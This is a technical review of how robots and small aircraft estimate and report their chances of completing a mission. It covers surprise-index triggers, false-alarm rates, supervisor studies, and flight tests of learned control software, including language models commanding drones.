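Two features of the simulation made the problem easier than it would be for an aircraft. The world model was an exact copy of the environment except for obstacles the vehicle had not yet seen, so the new rollouts were reliable once it saw them. The vehicle also saw craters before reaching them, whereas a small aircraft usually can't see stronger wind ahead, and its position changes only after the wind begins to push it.

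### Tests on a ground robot

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* describes tests with a small wheeled robot, first in simulation and then in a laboratory. The robot followed a fixed path in a 4 by 10 m area and stopped if something blocked it. Its world model was a detailed simulator containing a copy of the robot and every known obstacle. Once a second, the software compared the robot's position along three axes with the stored predictions.

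The researchers ran 20 trials in each of three conditions. The rough ground slowed the simulated robot by half and added random changes to its velocity. In the laboratory, they used sandbags for the rough ground and a cardboard box for the obstacle.

| Condition | Average MQA, simulated robot | Average MQA, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
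| Blocked path, missing from the world model | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The MQA distinguished all three conditions in both settings. When the world model lacked the rough ground or the obstacle, the average fell less on the real robot than in simulation. The averages of 0.88 and 0.91 are surprisingly high. If a model predicts the spread of positions correctly, the surprise index is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5, and the lowest of three independent indices averages 0.25. The robot must have stayed much closer to the predicted path than the predicted spread implied.

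A likely reason is that the researchers set a minimum standard deviation of 1 m, at least in their tests of the trigger threshold, to guard against an overconfident model. At that minimum, the index falls below 0.05 only when the robot is about 2 m (half the width of the test area) from its predicted position. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often a well-calibrated model would raise false alarms.

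To choose a trigger threshold, the researchers tried seven values from 0 to 1 in 140 simulated runs. The robot met unknown rough ground after about 20 seconds and an unknown wall after about 40. The software made only the initial assessment at a threshold of 0 and reassessed almost continually at a threshold of 1.

Higher thresholds gave more accurate assessments but used more computing time. The threshold had a correlation of −0.75 with the assessment error and 0.86 with the share of task time spent computing. A threshold close to zero was a good compromise, and the researchers used 0.05 in their later demonstration. They suggest a higher value for a rover on Mars, which should be cautious, than for a food-delivery robot in a city.

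The researchers measured accuracy by comparing each assessment with a reference GOA, which the same world model recomputed at every time step. The error therefore measures how out of date an assessment was, not whether it correctly predicted the robot's success. The researchers also excluded computing time from the robot's 60-second driving limit, so a slow assessment could not make the task fail.

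In the demonstration, a real robot made ten trips on which a cardboard box appeared in its path. The robot stopped and fell behind the stored predictions of its position. The software then ran new rollouts and reported "very bad confidence". The paper's first author, acting as supervisor, drove the robot around the box by remote control. A second assessment gave "very good confidence", and the robot continued to its goal.

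The first report was correct because the robot's camera had detected the box and the software had added it to the world model. A tag on the box made it easy to identify, and a motion-capture system supplied the robot's exact position. An aircraft in changing wind has no tag to identify the change and no motion-capture system to supply its position.

### False alarms and missed changes

A trigger threshold of 0.05 produces a false alarm in 5% of checks on a single quantity, even if the model is perfect. With three independent quantities, the chance that at least one falls below the threshold is $1-0.95^3$, or about 14%. An aircraft that checks once a second would average eight or nine false alarms in a 60-second mission. These would probably come in clusters, because position errors last for several seconds.

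Using few rollouts makes this worse. Five percent of 25 rollouts is only 1.25, so the software can't find the 5% tail reliably by counting. Fitting a bell curve helps, but its mean and standard deviation have sampling errors. The table shows the average false-alarm rate when the real distribution is a bell curve.

| Rollouts | One quantity | Three independent quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5% | 14% |
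| 25 | 7% | 19% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |

A lower threshold would reduce these rates. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 180 independent checks to 5% would require a threshold of about 0.0003, which corresponds to an error of 3.6 standard deviations. But 25 rollouts contain almost no information about such rare events.

Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023), in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making*, offer a way to test several quantities together. If the predictions follow a joint bell curve with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the software first computes the overall distance between the observations $y$ and the predictions:

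$$\epsilon=(y-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(y-\mu),\qquad \mathrm{SI}=1-F_{\chi^2_k}(\epsilon)$$

The covariance describes how much each quantity varies and which ones vary together. $F_{\chi^2_k}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution for $k$ observed values, which can be evaluated without rollouts. A single joint test at 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of 5% instead of 14%. It can also detect moderate deviations that occur together. Three independent quantities with an index of 0.06 each would not trigger the original method, but their joint index of 0.014 would trigger the joint test.

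Ratheesh and colleagues also extend the formula to a sequence of observations, but the resulting joint index can miss a lasting change in the wind. Suppose the aircraft drifts one standard deviation further than expected in each of ten seconds, always in the same direction. The joint index for the ten drifts is 0.44, which is unremarkable, because the formula ignores their shared direction. The aircraft's position after ten seconds is 3.2 standard deviations from the prediction, which gives an index of 0.002. Comparing the position with a stored long-range prediction, as Event-Triggered GOA does, is therefore better for this kind of change.

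That comparison fails if the stored predictions don't form a single bell curve. In still air, the aircraft in the 2025 experiment turned either left or right at the start. Suppose at some moment half the rollouts are 100 m to the left and half are 100 m to the right, with a standard deviation of 15 m within each group. The ground robot's software would fit one bell curve to both groups, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 101 m. An aircraft blown 60 m beyond the right-hand group would then have an index of 0.11, which would not trigger an alarm. An aircraft flying down the middle, where no rollout went, would have an index of 1. Comparing the flight only with rollouts that turned the same way would help, but would leave only about a dozen of the 25 rollouts.

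A more basic difficulty is that an unsurprising observation can still decide the outcome. Suppose that on the earlier 550 m upwind flight, the forecast wind of 5 m/s has a standard error of 2 m/s, and the rollouts include this uncertainty. They give a 66% chance of arriving within 60 seconds. If the real wind is 7 m/s, the aircraft stays one standard deviation behind the average prediction throughout the flight. The surprise index stays at 0.32, so the software never reassesses the mission, although the aircraft's ground speed soon shows that it will arrive nine seconds late.

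### A new assessment from an old wind map

If the software reassesses the mission, it reruns the same world model. The ground robot's camera corrected that model before the new rollouts began. An aircraft with a wrong wind map needs a similar correction, or its reassessment will repeat the error.

Suppose, for example, that on the upwind flight the map gives a wind of 5 m/s with no uncertainty, the real wind is 7 m/s, and new rollouts take no time.

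| Time of assessment | Distance flown | Forecast arrival, old map | Forecast arrival, corrected map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 0 m | 55 s | 69 s |
| 10 s | 80 m | 57 s | 69 s |
| 20 s | 160 m | 59 s | 69 s |
| 30 s | 240 m | 61 s | 69 s |

With the old map, the software would keep forecasting success until 25 seconds into the flight. Each assessment would start from the aircraft's true position but assume that the headwind was about to weaken to 5 m/s.

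The software therefore has to estimate the wind and update the map before it runs new rollouts. The surprise index can't identify what needs updating. An aircraft might be late because of a headwind, a weak motor or ice on its wings. The cause matters because a headwind becomes a tailwind if the route later turns around, while a weak motor would still limit the aircraft. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* acknowledges that the MQA indicates when competency may have changed but not how, and suggests that a supervisor could supply information the robot's sensors miss.

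### Computing while flying

Conlon and colleagues (2025) needed 46.7 seconds to run 25 rollouts, which would take up most of their 60-second mission. An aircraft flying at 15 m/s can't stop and wait for the answer, so it would travel about 700 m in that time.

A later trigger leaves less of the mission to simulate, but also less time to use the result. If computing time is proportional to the length of flight being simulated, new rollouts take 78% as long as the rest of the mission. After a trigger at 10 seconds, the report would arrive at 49 seconds, leaving 11 seconds to act on it. The proportion is the same for a longer mission, so with 50 minutes of flight remaining, the rollouts would take 39 minutes.

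Rollouts don't depend on one another, so separate processors can run them at the same time. The laptop took 46.7 seconds to run 25 rollouts, or about 1.9 seconds each if it ran them one after another. In that case, 25 processors would finish the batch in about 1.9 seconds, and the aircraft would fly 28 m in that time. If the laptop was already running four at a time, a single rollout took up to 7.5 seconds, and the aircraft would fly about 110 m before 25 processors finished the batch.

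This seems the most promising solution because it needs no new theory. A 2.6 kg aircraft may not be able to carry and power so many processors, but a computer on the ground could do the work, as a separate laptop already did for the live ground robot. But the aircraft would need a dependable radio link, and it might lose that link on the same missions where the supervisor can't see what is happening.

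In a 2022 master's thesis at the University of Colorado, Jamison McGinley proposed approximating and reusing rollouts to reduce computing time. Conlon and colleagues note that the method has not been applied directly to aircraft, and that a change during flight can easily make old rollouts invalid.

Reusing the stored rollouts could still work if they covered the new conditions. On the upwind flight with an uncertain forecast, the software could give more weight to the rollouts whose progress matched the real flight. Most of these would have winds near 7 m/s and arrive late, so the predicted chance of success would fall without any new simulation or surprise trigger. But a batch of 25 would have only about three rollouts with winds between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s. A batch of 500 would have about 60, but would take about 16 minutes to run before take-off.

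**Precomputed tables.** The software could also simulate many situations before the flight and look up the nearest one when conditions change. Five wind speeds, eight wind directions, four battery levels and six points along the route make 960 situations. At 46.7 seconds each, simulating them would take up to 12.5 hours on the same laptop. This is practical for a route planned the day before, but not for a team that chooses its sites on arrival. Any errors in the simulator would also carry over into the table.

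An aircraft can loiter while it waits if it has enough time and battery. Under the 2025 battery model, circling for 46.7 seconds at half thrust would use 39% of the charge. An aircraft that can fly for an hour would use only about 1.3% of its endurance in that time. The aircraft would also have to correct for wind. Otherwise, a 7 m/s wind would carry it 327 m downwind in that time, and flying back at an airspeed of 15 m/s would take another 41 seconds.

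Turning back during the computation protects the aircraft but sacrifices the mission. It makes most sense when the outward flight has a tailwind. With a 7 m/s tailwind, another 46.7 seconds of outward flight would take the aircraft 1,027 m further away and add 128 seconds to its return. The decision to save the aircraft shouldn't wait for rollouts. A simple calculation of the battery needed to get home is much faster, and run-time assurance can use it to decide when to switch to a safe backup.

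### Monitors that need no rollouts

Past missions can also supply a forecast. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues start with the assumptions behind a robot's software, such as "the robot moves at the expected speed". For each assumption, they try to write an alignment checker, a small program that tests whether the assumption holds. Progress checkers measure broader results, such as average speed or the share of the route completed. They can reveal problems that no alignment checker covers, which partly answers the objection that designers can't list every assumption.

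At each moment, the software finds the most similar moments in its records of past runs. Every record contains a scaling factor, $\eta$, which is the time the robot really needed to finish divided by the time its planner expected. The forecast for the current run is

$$\hat T=t+\bar C_t\,\eta$$

where $t$ is the time elapsed and $\bar C_t$ is the planner's estimate of the time remaining. The probability of success is the share of similar records that put $\hat T$ within the time limit, with closer matches counting more.

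On the upwind flight with the wrong map, the planner would predict another 47 seconds after the first 10. If past flights with the same speed shortfall took 1.25 times as long as planned, the forecast arrival would be $10+47\times1.25$, or about 69 seconds. This forecast is correct even though the software has not identified the cause of the delay. But the method depends on records of similar flights, and a factor learned on upwind legs would be wrong for a route that later turned downwind.

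Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks and on a robot arm arranging blocks. In one navigation task, they varied the camera noise, camera distortion, wheel speed and steering bias in 41 runs in each of four mazes. The rate of violated assumptions correlated with completion time at 0.78 to 0.89. The researchers had caused the violations deliberately and written checkers for most of the assumptions involved, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles an unforeseen problem. They also simulated a sudden change partway through this task, but in only three runs.

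The arm learned from 30 trial runs, 20 of them with a badly adjusted camera. When a trial failed, the arm misplaced blocks. An aircraft would need records of flights that went badly in strong wind, which are expensive and dangerous to collect. Simulated flights could supply these records, but the forecast would then depend on the simulator again.

The second-level check from *Improving Robot Proficiency Self Assessment via Meta Assessment* estimates whether such a forecast is correct. It uses the current moment's distance from the nearest records, the forecast's confidence level, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. It reduced the calibration error from 24.4 to 2.6 percentage points for the arm and from 9.2 to 0.7 points in simulated navigation.

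Cao and colleagues also report that discriminability rose from 0.774 to 0.948 for the arm, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the first figure is for distinguishing successful trials from failed ones, and the second is for distinguishing correct forecasts from incorrect ones. Extra training data sometimes worked better than a second model. In simulated navigation, it raised the original model's discriminability from 0.916 to 0.985, compared with 0.939 for the second model.

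The distance to the nearest records measures how unfamiliar the current conditions are, so it works as a simple out-of-distribution detector. An aircraft could use it to report that its forecast is based on little relevant experience. Unless the detector examined stretches of flight at least as long as the gusts, it would miss gusts that last longer than those in training, as would an ensemble that predicts one second at a time.

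Conformal prediction can control the false alarms of any of these monitors. For example, the software can record the largest prediction error in each of 99 past flights and set its alarm limit at the 95th smallest of those errors. A new flight under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, however many checks the software makes during the flight. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve. The 5% guarantee requires at least 19 past flights, and with exactly 19, the limit is the largest error among them.

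The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed changes. A limit based on flights in all kinds of weather could be so high that a serious change would stay below it. A limit based on flights in calm weather would detect strong wind more readily, but would also raise an alarm on windy days when the aircraft could still complete its mission.

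## What should the supervisor be told, and does it help?

A new forecast is useful only if it leads the supervisor to a better decision. Researchers have tested this mainly with online participants supervising simulated ground vehicles. Accurate reports helped participants avoid failures, but participants also tended to follow reports whose wording the software had picked at random.

### Approving or cancelling a delivery

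Brett Israelsen's study used the simulated delivery truck that has to evade pursuers. He recruited 255 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them randomly generated maps. For each map, they decided whether to authorise the delivery or cancel it. They earned money if the delivery succeeded, lost a lot if the truck was captured, and lost a little if they cancelled. Different groups saw a report on the expected outcome, the quality of the planner, both, or neither.

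The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, and its members trusted the truck slightly more. Israelsen and colleagues summarise these results in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, whose 2025 journal version contains no new experiment with people. They argue that trust rose only slightly because participants had learned what to expect from a truck with a difficult task, but the reports may instead have had little effect on trust. Researchers could help settle this by asking participants how often they expected the truck to succeed and comparing the answers with its real success rate.

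Of the studies, this one most resembles an aircraft launch decision, because participants could only approve or cancel the mission and could not drive the truck themselves.

### Sharing control of a robot

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants had to get a simulated robot across a grid about 30 squares long. Craters ended the task, and debris knocked the robot off course. Participants could switch between automatic and manual control at any time, or abort.

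Each participant saw a confidence label before some tasks but not others. There were five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". The software calculated the label from 100 simulated trips for one group and picked it at random for the other. In each group, some participants had a robot that followed its plan, and the rest had one that made a random move half the time.

| Comparison | Effect on task outcomes | Effect on trust |
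|---|---|---|
| Good robot or erratic robot | fewer failures with the good robot (V = 0.35) | large increase with the good robot (d = 1.0 for reliability, 1.13 for capability) |
| Accurate report or no report | fewer failures with the report (V = 0.22) | no significant change (p = 0.25 for reliability, 0.06 for capability) |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are related, from 0 to 1, and Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. The value of 0.22 may be too high, because the paper's test statistic and sample size give about 0.15. The tests treat each participant's roughly eight tasks as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Even if the published figures are correct, the quality of the robot mattered more than the report.

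Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, which explains at least part of the drop in failures. More aborts may be good for an aircraft, since cancelling a mission is usually better than crashing. But a cancelled flight collects no data, so a trial has to count successes as well as failures.

*I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports better performance and "increased trust". The project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* lists both papers as coming from the same 155-person study, so this is not independent confirmation.

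### Tests with real robots

In the 2024 ground-robot demonstration from *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, the supervisor's screen showed the robot's position, orientation and next waypoint, the mission time, a map, confidence labels, and a button for requesting a new assessment. The supervisor was the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked, and the demonstration included no trips without reports for comparison. It therefore shows that the interface works, but not that it improves supervisors' decisions.

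A later study had 21 participants work with a live ground robot while they did other tasks. Its project page, *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, describes the aim but gives no results. *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues, 2025) covers work on ground exploration at the Mars Desert Research Station, where crews rehearse planetary missions.

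The two large studies used no real hardware, and neither they nor the 2024 demonstration involved an aircraft or weather. Their results support giving supervisors accurate reports in general, but they don't show which report would help someone supervising an aircraft in changing wind.

### A number, a label or a reason

A supervisor has to compare the chance of success with the cost of failure. If a success is worth $B$, a failure costs $C$, and cancelling costs nothing, launching is worthwhile when the probability of success $p$ satisfies

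$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

If failure costs twice as much as success is worth, the supervisor should launch only when the chance of success is above 67%.

A label can fail to show a change that crosses this limit. Suppose the supervisor needs at least two sites visited. In the batch of 25 rollouts used earlier to explain GOA, 21 met that threshold. In a new batch with gustier wind, 10 rollouts visit one site, 12 visit three and 3 visit four. Only 15 now succeed, but they exceed the threshold by enough to keep the score high.

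| Form of report | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| GOA score | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Label, on the 2025 scale | very good | very good |
| Rollouts that succeed | 21 of 25 (84%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Stated reason | wind as forecast | gusts above forecast |

The supervisor should launch in the first case and wait in the second, but both cases get the same label. The score falls, but the supervisor could not work out from 0.53 that four missions in ten would fail.

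The one advantage of labels is that they don't suggest more precision than 25 rollouts per batch can support. The difference between 84% and 60% is only about two standard errors, so some of it could be chance. Giving the count with the percentage, as in "15 of 25 simulated flights", shows how small the sample is without hiding the drop.

Even a plain number can represent two different situations. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of ways to help people trust autonomous systems appropriately, describes Aitken's proposal to report confidence from −1 to 1, where 0 means total uncertainty. But outcome scores can also be 0 when the software has good evidence that gains and losses will balance. A supervisor needs to distinguish a well-tested even chance from a forecast for wind the model has no data on, because more information could greatly improve only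 the second.

A reason can help the supervisor choose what to do. "Gusts above forecast" suggests waiting, while "battery weaker than expected" suggests changing the battery. But a wrong reason, such as blaming a headwind when the motor is weak, can mislead the supervisor. When the software can't identify the cause, "20 seconds behind schedule, cause unknown" is a better report than a guess.

The supervisor could also ask for more detail when needed. In *Can you do this?* (2020), Frasca, Krause and colleagues programmed a small humanoid robot to answer spoken questions about its chances of success before, during and after a task. The demonstration shows that such a dialogue is possible, but there may not be time for one during a flight.

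For an aircraft, the most useful short report would probably combine the success count, the main reason if the software can identify it, and the time by which the supervisor has to act.

### Deciding while the aircraft keeps flying

The robot in the 2024 demonstration could stand still until the supervisor approved the next step, but a fixed-wing aircraft would have to circle, which may not be safe in the wind that caused the alarm. Unlike participants in the grid study, the supervisor also can't take manual control. The supervisor can only choose to continue, change the mission, circle or turn back, and some of these options soon become unavailable.

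Suppose an aircraft with an airspeed of 15 m/s and an hour of battery flies directly downwind. If it keeps no battery in reserve, it can fly out for 20 minutes in a 5 m/s wind and still get home, but for only 16 minutes in a 7 m/s wind. A correct report of the stronger wind that arrives after 17 minutes is too late to save the aircraft, unless it can land somewhere else.

If the rollouts take 2 seconds, the radio link takes 1 second each way and the supervisor needs 10 seconds to decide, the aircraft receives a command 14 seconds after the rollouts start. In the 7 m/s wind, it travels 308 m further away in that time and needs another 39 seconds to fly the same distance back. Faster computing would hardly help here, because the supervisor's decision takes 10 of the 14 seconds.

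Conlon and colleagues point out that supervisors of aircraft beyond visual range may have to interpret complicated sensor data. They can't see whether the aircraft is struggling. If the link is slow, the aircraft's report describes a situation that has already changed, so it should include the time of the observation. Before take-off, the software also needs a set response for when no answer arrives, such as turning back, and the supervisor needs to know what that response is.

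One change in the wind can affect every aircraft in the area. If six aircraft send reports at the same moment and the supervisor spends 10 seconds on each, the last one waits 50 seconds. Listing the aircraft by confidence could put them in the wrong order, because one with a 70% chance of success and 20 seconds to turn back needs attention before one with a 40% chance and ten minutes.

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* suggests that a report of "fair" confidence could prompt the supervisor to watch a robot more closely without taking control. This is reasonable for one robot, but a supervisor can't closely watch six aircraft at once. The grid study also provides little evidence about "fair" reports, because its statistical test for accurate reports compared only four of the five labels and seems to have left out "fair".

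### When a confident report is wrong

The grid study measured reliance by comparing the robot's moves with the participant's:

$$\text{control proportion}=\frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{participant}}}$$

A value of 1 means the robot made every move, and −1 means the participant did. Conlon and colleagues analysed accurate and random reports together and found that participants drove by hand significantly more after "bad" or "very bad" reports than after the other three labels. The researchers saw a tendency to follow the report whether or not it was accurate.

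This points to a risk of over-reliance, although the test doesn't show how strongly people followed the random reports alone. Participants didn't know which kind of report they were getting and had only about four tasks with reports to find out. Supervisors with more experience might learn to ignore a poor report, but with real aircraft they would have to learn this from failed missions.

Random labels also differ from the errors a supervisor should expect in bad weather. A world model that understates the effect of wind will produce overconfident reports on every windy day, but its reports may be accurate on calm days, when the supervisor is learning to trust them. The grid study may have included a similar case. As the paper describes the method, the software simulated a robot that followed its plan, even when the real one made a random move half the time. If so, some of the reports counted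 as accurate were overconfident. Results for the participants who received those reports would have been especially relevant to an aircraft with a wrong wind model, but the paper doesn't give them separately.

Such a report can be worse than none. Suppose again that a failure loses twice as much as a success gains, and that the report gives an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 50%. The supervisor launches ten missions. Five succeed and five fail, for a net loss equal to the value of five successes. A supervisor who had no report and kept the aircraft on the ground would have lost nothing.

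An underconfident report causes the opposite problem, because the supervisor cancels missions that would have succeeded. People also don't always follow warnings. Participants in the grid study still used automatic control on some tasks after accurate reports of "bad" or "very bad" confidence, and Conlon and colleagues suggest looking for a bias towards automation.

Israelsen and colleagues propose showing the supervisor all five confidence factors, or reporting the lowest as a summary, so that low confidence in the model would override a good outcome score. This would give some protection against overconfidence, but only if the software could detect the fault in its model, and the 2025 aircraft software had no factor for that.

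### What a live trial would have to measure

A trial should randomly assign supervisors to receive no report, a label, a success count, or a count with a reason, and should give every group the same weather forecast. Some missions should take place in wind that differs from the forecast, so that the trial also tests whether supervisors notice bad reports.

In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues separate the quality of a robot's self-assessment from how well the robot communicates it and how well a person understands it. They list measures for each stage, including communication delay, comprehension time, interventions, workload and trust. The distinction matters because a bad decision could come from a wrong forecast, a late message or a misunderstood label, and each needs a different remedy.

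To measure understanding, the researchers could ask supervisors to estimate the chance of success before and after seeing the report. Comparing both estimates with the flight results would show whether the report had improved the supervisors' judgement or only increased their confidence. The researchers should also record whether each command reached the aircraft in time to make a difference, and repeat the measurements with several aircraft per supervisor.

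Cancelled missions are the hardest to assess because nobody can tell whether the supervisor avoided a failure or gave up a success. The team could let the aircraft attempt a random sample of them anyway, with a safety pilot ready to take over, as long as the likely failure was a missed site or a low battery rather than a crash.

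## What have real flights of learning-based aircraft shown?

Nobody appears to have published results from a flight in which a learning-based aircraft reported to a supervisor how likely it was to complete its mission. Searches of research papers and the web up to October 2026 found none. They did not cover news reports, and a military team could have flown such an aircraft without publishing the results. But learned software has flown many aircraft, from palm-sized drones to jets, and some of these flights tested whether skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world.

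### Looking for an aircraft that reports its competence

DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme was the most likely source of such a flight because it planned demonstrations on military platforms. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports that each team was also to demonstrate its work on a platform it supplied, but DARPA's programme page gives no results from any demonstration.

Some interim results are public. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) gives one team's scores from the programme's second year.

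| Measure | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | whether the system identifies the conditions that control its competence | above 95% |
| Correctness | how often it correctly predicts the strategy the machine will use | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a distribution of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | how often performance falls within the band it predicts | 80% for a simple summary, 99% with all the conditions it had identified |

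The best scores depend on the form of the report. Predicting a distribution of strategies is a different test from naming the one the machine will use. The 99% score for fidelity required the full set of conditions. The summary scored 80%, and a supervisor with ten seconds to decide would probably read that instead. The paper lists controlling drone swarms as a next step, so the scores are not evidence about that use.

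In the same programme, Charles River Analytics' *ALPACA* describes a learning agent that navigates a robot outdoors, and a framework for explaining how different environments affect the agent's competence.

The Colorado and Draper researchers have worked with a simulated unmanned aircraft, which was one of the two reinforcement learning environments in which Acharya and colleagues tested their long-range forecasts. But in 2025 Conlon and colleagues still listed tests on live aircraft, with people supervising, as future research.

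### Military flights before 2025

Software trained by machine learning was flying large military aircraft before that paper appeared. In December 2022, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, a US drone manufacturer, tested three reinforcement learning algorithms in flights from its site at El Mirage, California. According to the company's account in Unmanned Systems Technology (2023), one of the algorithms steered a live aircraft through its mission while avoiding threats.

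Seapower reports that in another of the company's tests, a reinforcement learning agent flew an Avenger, a jet-powered drone, for close to 30 minutes. The Avenger practised chasing and avoiding as part of a swarm that combined real and simulated elements. Mixing the two is a sensible way to test dangerous manoeuvres, because the real aircraft flies through real air but can't collide with a simulated opponent.

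The best-known flights are those of the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that carries people. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA Announce Breakthrough in Aerospace Machine Learning* (US Air Force Research Laboratory, 2024) describes how the school and DARPA used it to test artificial intelligence algorithms for air combat. The version of the announcement on DVIDS, the US military's media service, adds that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, planned to fly in the aircraft and watch the software in simulated combat.

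Chris Ristich, a director at AFRL, described three stages of testing: a digital environment, the X-62A for exploring new behaviour quickly, and uncrewed aircraft for final validation. The crewed X-62A stage is useful because pilots can notice odd behaviour that the designers did not think to measure. But if pilots had to take over to save the aircraft, any check of the software's confidence would need to count that flight as a failure, even though the aircraft landed safely.

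Learned software also flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for three hours over the Eglin test range. AVweb's *Air Force Tests ‘Responsible’ AI Combat System* reports that researchers challenged the software with surprises during the flight and said it handled them. They had refined the algorithms with "millions of hours" of simulation and with real flights of the Valkyrie and other aircraft, so the flight doesn't show how well software prepared only in simulation would perform.

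These flights show that learned software can command a full-sized aircraft outside a simulator. The accounts come from the organisations that built or paid for the software, and they describe successful demonstrations but don't give success rates over comparable missions. A supervisor could not use them to judge how much more often the Valkyrie would fail in strong wind than in light wind.

### A drone trained in generated worlds

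Much of the newer published work uses small quadcopters, which are cheap enough to fly repeatedly. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FlyMirage*, tested how the choice of training data affects a drone's ability to follow written instructions in places it has never seen. They generated their own data as follows:

1. A language model describes a scene of a randomly chosen type, such as a living room, and an image generator draws it.
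2. A third model turns the description and the picture into a three-dimensional world.
3. Detection software locates the objects in that world.
4. A trajectory planner computes smooth flights between the objects, within the limits of how a drone can move.
5. Another language model discards flights with poor images and writes an instruction for each of the rest.

The result was 1,100 scenes and more than 110,000 flights. Each scene cost about two dollars and took about an hour to process. Hiring people to fly real drones for the same purpose costs around 100 dollars an hour.

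The researchers then trained π0, a general-purpose robot model, on this data and separately on each of three existing data sets. They tested the four versions on about 200 simulated flights through detailed scans of real places. A flight succeeded if the drone finished within 0.5 m of the target and faced within 45 degrees of the right direction. They then tested the two best versions in real flights.

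| Training data | Success in simulation | Real flights indoors | Real flights outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFly | 0% | none | none |
| UAV-Flow | 1.5% | none | none |
| IndoorUAV | 23.6% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| FlyMirage | 55.4% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Ten flights are too few to estimate any of these rates precisely, but the difference outdoors may arise because IndoorUAV contains only indoor scenes, while the generated worlds include outdoor ones. The amount of training data explains only part of FlyMirage's advantage. When Li and colleagues cut every data set to about 35,000 flights, the FlyMirage version still succeeded in 48.7% of the simulated tests, about twice the rate of the IndoorUAV version. Training the FlyMirage version on homes alone reduced its success rate from 55.4% to 45.1%.

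The version trained on UAV-Flow almost never succeeded, even though human pilots collected much of that data by flying real drones. The researchers point out that UAV-Flow was made for a different task, precise control through language, so its data isn't necessarily bad. The result suggests that real flights help little if they don't cover what the aircraft will have to do.

In the simulated tests, the FlyMirage version met the conditions for success at some point during 75.9% of its flights, but finished in a successful position in only 55.4%. So in about one flight in five, the drone reached its goal but ended somewhere else. It may not have recognised that it had arrived, and a system that can't tell when it has finished a task would be badly placed to judge how well the task is going.

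### What the outdoor flights did not test

Li and colleagues give no wind speed for the outdoor flights. The generated worlds vary in appearance but not in air movement, so the training data contains nothing about wind. In flight, the drone sends its camera image and position to a server, where the learned model picks the next waypoint. A conventional planner then plans a collision-free path there, and the drone sends a new image as it approaches.

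The learned model therefore never has to deal with a gust directly. If wind pushes the drone sideways, conventional software has to bring it back. The outdoor results mainly test whether the model can navigate unfamiliar surroundings. If the drone had failed more often on a windy day, the conventional software could have been at fault.

The learned world model in Conlon and colleagues' simulation had to predict how the aircraft would respond to the wind. Neural-Fly also works at this lower level of control, which the FlyMirage flights do not test.

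The generated training flights are also much shorter, averaging 4.8 m, while the simulated aircraft started about 220 m from its nearest site. A quadcopter can hover if the server is slow to respond, and a headwind uses little extra battery over a few metres. The longer mission could fail from small losses that build up over a minute.

### Learned decisions above an ordinary autopilot

Other recent flights divide the work similarly. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026), language models command real quadcopters. A server checks each command before passing it on, and standard autopilot software keeps the drone stable. With a human safety pilot standing by, models from five companies flew a mission they had not seen before on two aircraft, and all ten combinations succeeded.

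The simulated results for long missions were less reassuring. A program following a fixed script completed a 37.8-minute mission despite losing its connection for four minutes. When a language model supervised the same mission, six of the nine scored trials failed.

Ramos Silva and Burke trace part of the trouble with multi-step missions to their own software. The server had data on only the current leg of the route, while the plan and the test for when it was complete existed only in the language model's working memory. The server's messages were nonetheless worded as if they described the entire mission, and the models acted on them as if they did. The researchers conclude that the component that holds the state of the mission should also report on its progress.

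The same rule makes sense for competency reports. If a flight controller that tracks only the current leg reports "mission on track", a supervisor will probably accept the report, as the language models did.

*Selective Agentic Recovery for UAV Autonomy with a Persistent Mission Runtime* (2026) comes closer to self-monitoring in flight. It describes a drone that flies with onboard software and uses a learned rule to decide when to ask a remote reasoning program for help. The rule uses summaries of the drone's progress, whether something is blocking it, and the level of risk. The tests used a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadcopter, with an obstacle in its way.

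A trial counted as a success if the drone finished within 1 m of its goal. Without help, the drone succeeded in none of ten trials and finished an average of 1.16 m away. With the new system, it asked for help once in each trial, succeeded in all ten, and finished an average of 0.19 m away. The success counts make the difference look greater than the distances do, but finishing about six times closer is still a large improvement.

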